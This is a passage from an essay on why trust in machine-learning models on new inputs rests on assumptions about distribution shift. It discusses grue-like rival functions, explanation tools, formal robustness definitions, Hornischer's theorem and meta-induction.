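The results were worse on photographs of celebrities, in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for another method when the developers could use group labels to choose its settings.

The main limit is that the unlabelled inputs must include some on which the rivals differ. If no photograph shows a cow away from grass, nothing in the data leads the heads to separate the animal from its background. A gemmologist before *t* is in the same position. Two heads also represent only two functions, and the right function may be neither of them.

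### Inspecting the mechanism

Inspecting a model's internal calculations can rule out a rival function even when no available input distinguishes it from the intended one. If none of a classifier's calculations use the corner pixel, the classifier cannot be computing *x* ⊕ *y*. This conclusion also applies to photographs with yellow corners that nobody has taken yet.

Grote and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation tool showed which parts of the image the classifier used. Lee and colleagues used a similar tool to choose between heads without new labels. On one training picture, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, and they knew the vehicle was the intended feature.

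But these tools don't show the whole mechanism. Many run the model on altered inputs and summarise how its outputs change. Freiesleben and Grote report that people can make several popular tools produce any explanation they like by changing how the model behaves where there are no real data. They also note that adding slight noise to an image greatly changes some heat maps of a model's attention, and that some heat maps hardly depend on the particular model. A tool's explanation can therefore have a grue-like rival, since it may be accurate for ordinary inputs and wrong for the rest. Tracing a network's actual calculations avoids this problem in principle, but it is much harder.

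A complete account of the mechanism would show which features the model uses on every possible input, but not whether those features will still indicate the right answer, so part of step 4 would remain open. For example, someone who knew that a network diagnosed pneumonia from the shape of a shadow would still need medical knowledge to judge whether that shape means the same thing in children as in adults.

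### Robust to what, and by how much

Freiesleben and Grote argue that calling a model "robust" means little until we specify four things. The *target* is what should stay stable, the *modifier* is what may change, the *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how much the target may vary. Let *T* be the target's original value and *T*(*m*) its value after someone sets the modifier to *m*. The target is robust if

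|*T* − *T*(*m*)| ≤ α for every *m* in the domain,

where α is the tolerance.

For one of the pneumonia networks, the target could be its AUC and the modifier could be the source of the images. The network's AUC was 0.116 lower on images from Indiana than on new images from the two training hospitals combined. If the domain contains only Indiana, the network is robust at a tolerance of 0.15 but not at 0.05. Its robustness to images from other hospitals is unknown.

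Every setting in the domain counts equally, however unlikely it is. So the function with the rare errors is not robust if the domain includes the shift, even though its expected accuracy may look excellent if the shift is improbable. Freiesleben and Grote add that a domain containing every possible change makes little sense, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that every model will do badly on some distribution.

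The definition makes the claim precise, but someone still has to choose the domain. Grote and colleagues describe the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process need be reliable only in circumstances close to the actual one, as defined by a measure of similarity. As with emeralds, the conclusion then depends mostly on which measure of similarity is chosen.

A theorem in Hornischer (2026), *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that we cannot use a single fixed distance to decide which answers to trust. Suppose we trust a network's answer "2" only if the network gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance. Suppose also that a picture of a 2 can change gradually into a picture of a 7 through a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the next. If all the network's "2" answers are trustworthy and it calls the first image a 2, it must also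 call the second a 2, then the third, and so on down to the 7. The only trustworthy behaviour would then be behaviour that the network shows on every input or on none.

Hornischer also proves a more general version that does not depend on gradual change. One way to avoid this result is to let the distance vary between inputs, so that it is smaller near ambiguous digits. Hornischer considers this too weak and thinks a probabilistic definition is more promising. On any of these definitions, what counts as "relevantly similar" in step 4 depends on the input and the purpose.

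### Where the assumptions come from

Supporting step 4 with the record of earlier models requires another induction, that the next model will keep working in use because most earlier ones did. Spelda and Stritecky point out in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that people make this induction and that the machine's own induction depends on it. To justify it statistically, we would have to assume that the situations in which people use models are a random sample from some stable distribution, or something similar. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can justify a model's future reliability without circularity.

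They recommend an alternative from Gerhard Schurz called meta-induction, which combines the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those that have succeeded so far. With *m* methods and *n* past rounds, its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

1.78 √(ln *m* / *n*).

For ten methods, that is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.9 after 100,000, whatever shifts occur. But the best method may still predict badly. A forecaster who projects green and one who projects grue also have identical records before *t*, so meta-induction gives them equal weight. Meta-induction can adapt only if the right answers eventually become available. Spelda and Stritecky discuss astrophysics networks that reconstruct distant objects from sparse data, where nobody can check the result by observing the object directly.

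So trust in a model on new inputs always depends on assumptions about how those inputs differ from the old ones. Each kind of evidence described here can narrow those assumptions, but none removes the need for them.

This need not be a problem, because we rely on thermometers in the same way. Someone who has checked a mercury thermometer only between 0 and 30 °C can reasonably trust it at 35 °C, but not at −50 °C, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. That knowledge rests on earlier inductions, but we still use thermometers. Freiesleben and Grote likewise say that the assumption that the distribution hasn't changed rests mainly on knowledge of the subject. A hospital that replaces one scanner with another of the same model has good reason to expect similar images.

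Duede argues that scientists trust instruments partly because they understand the processes inside them and so know when an instrument will fail. They seldom have that knowledge of a neural network. A radiologist may know everything relevant about a new scanner and still not know whether the network responds to some faint difference in the scanner's images. The radiologist can rely on background knowledge to support assumptions about lungs and scanners, but needs stress tests, retraining or inspection to support assumptions about the network.

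Background knowledge is least useful when someone chooses the new inputs to defeat the model. The developers of a spam filter may know a lot about last year's spam, but spammers can try new messages until one gets through.
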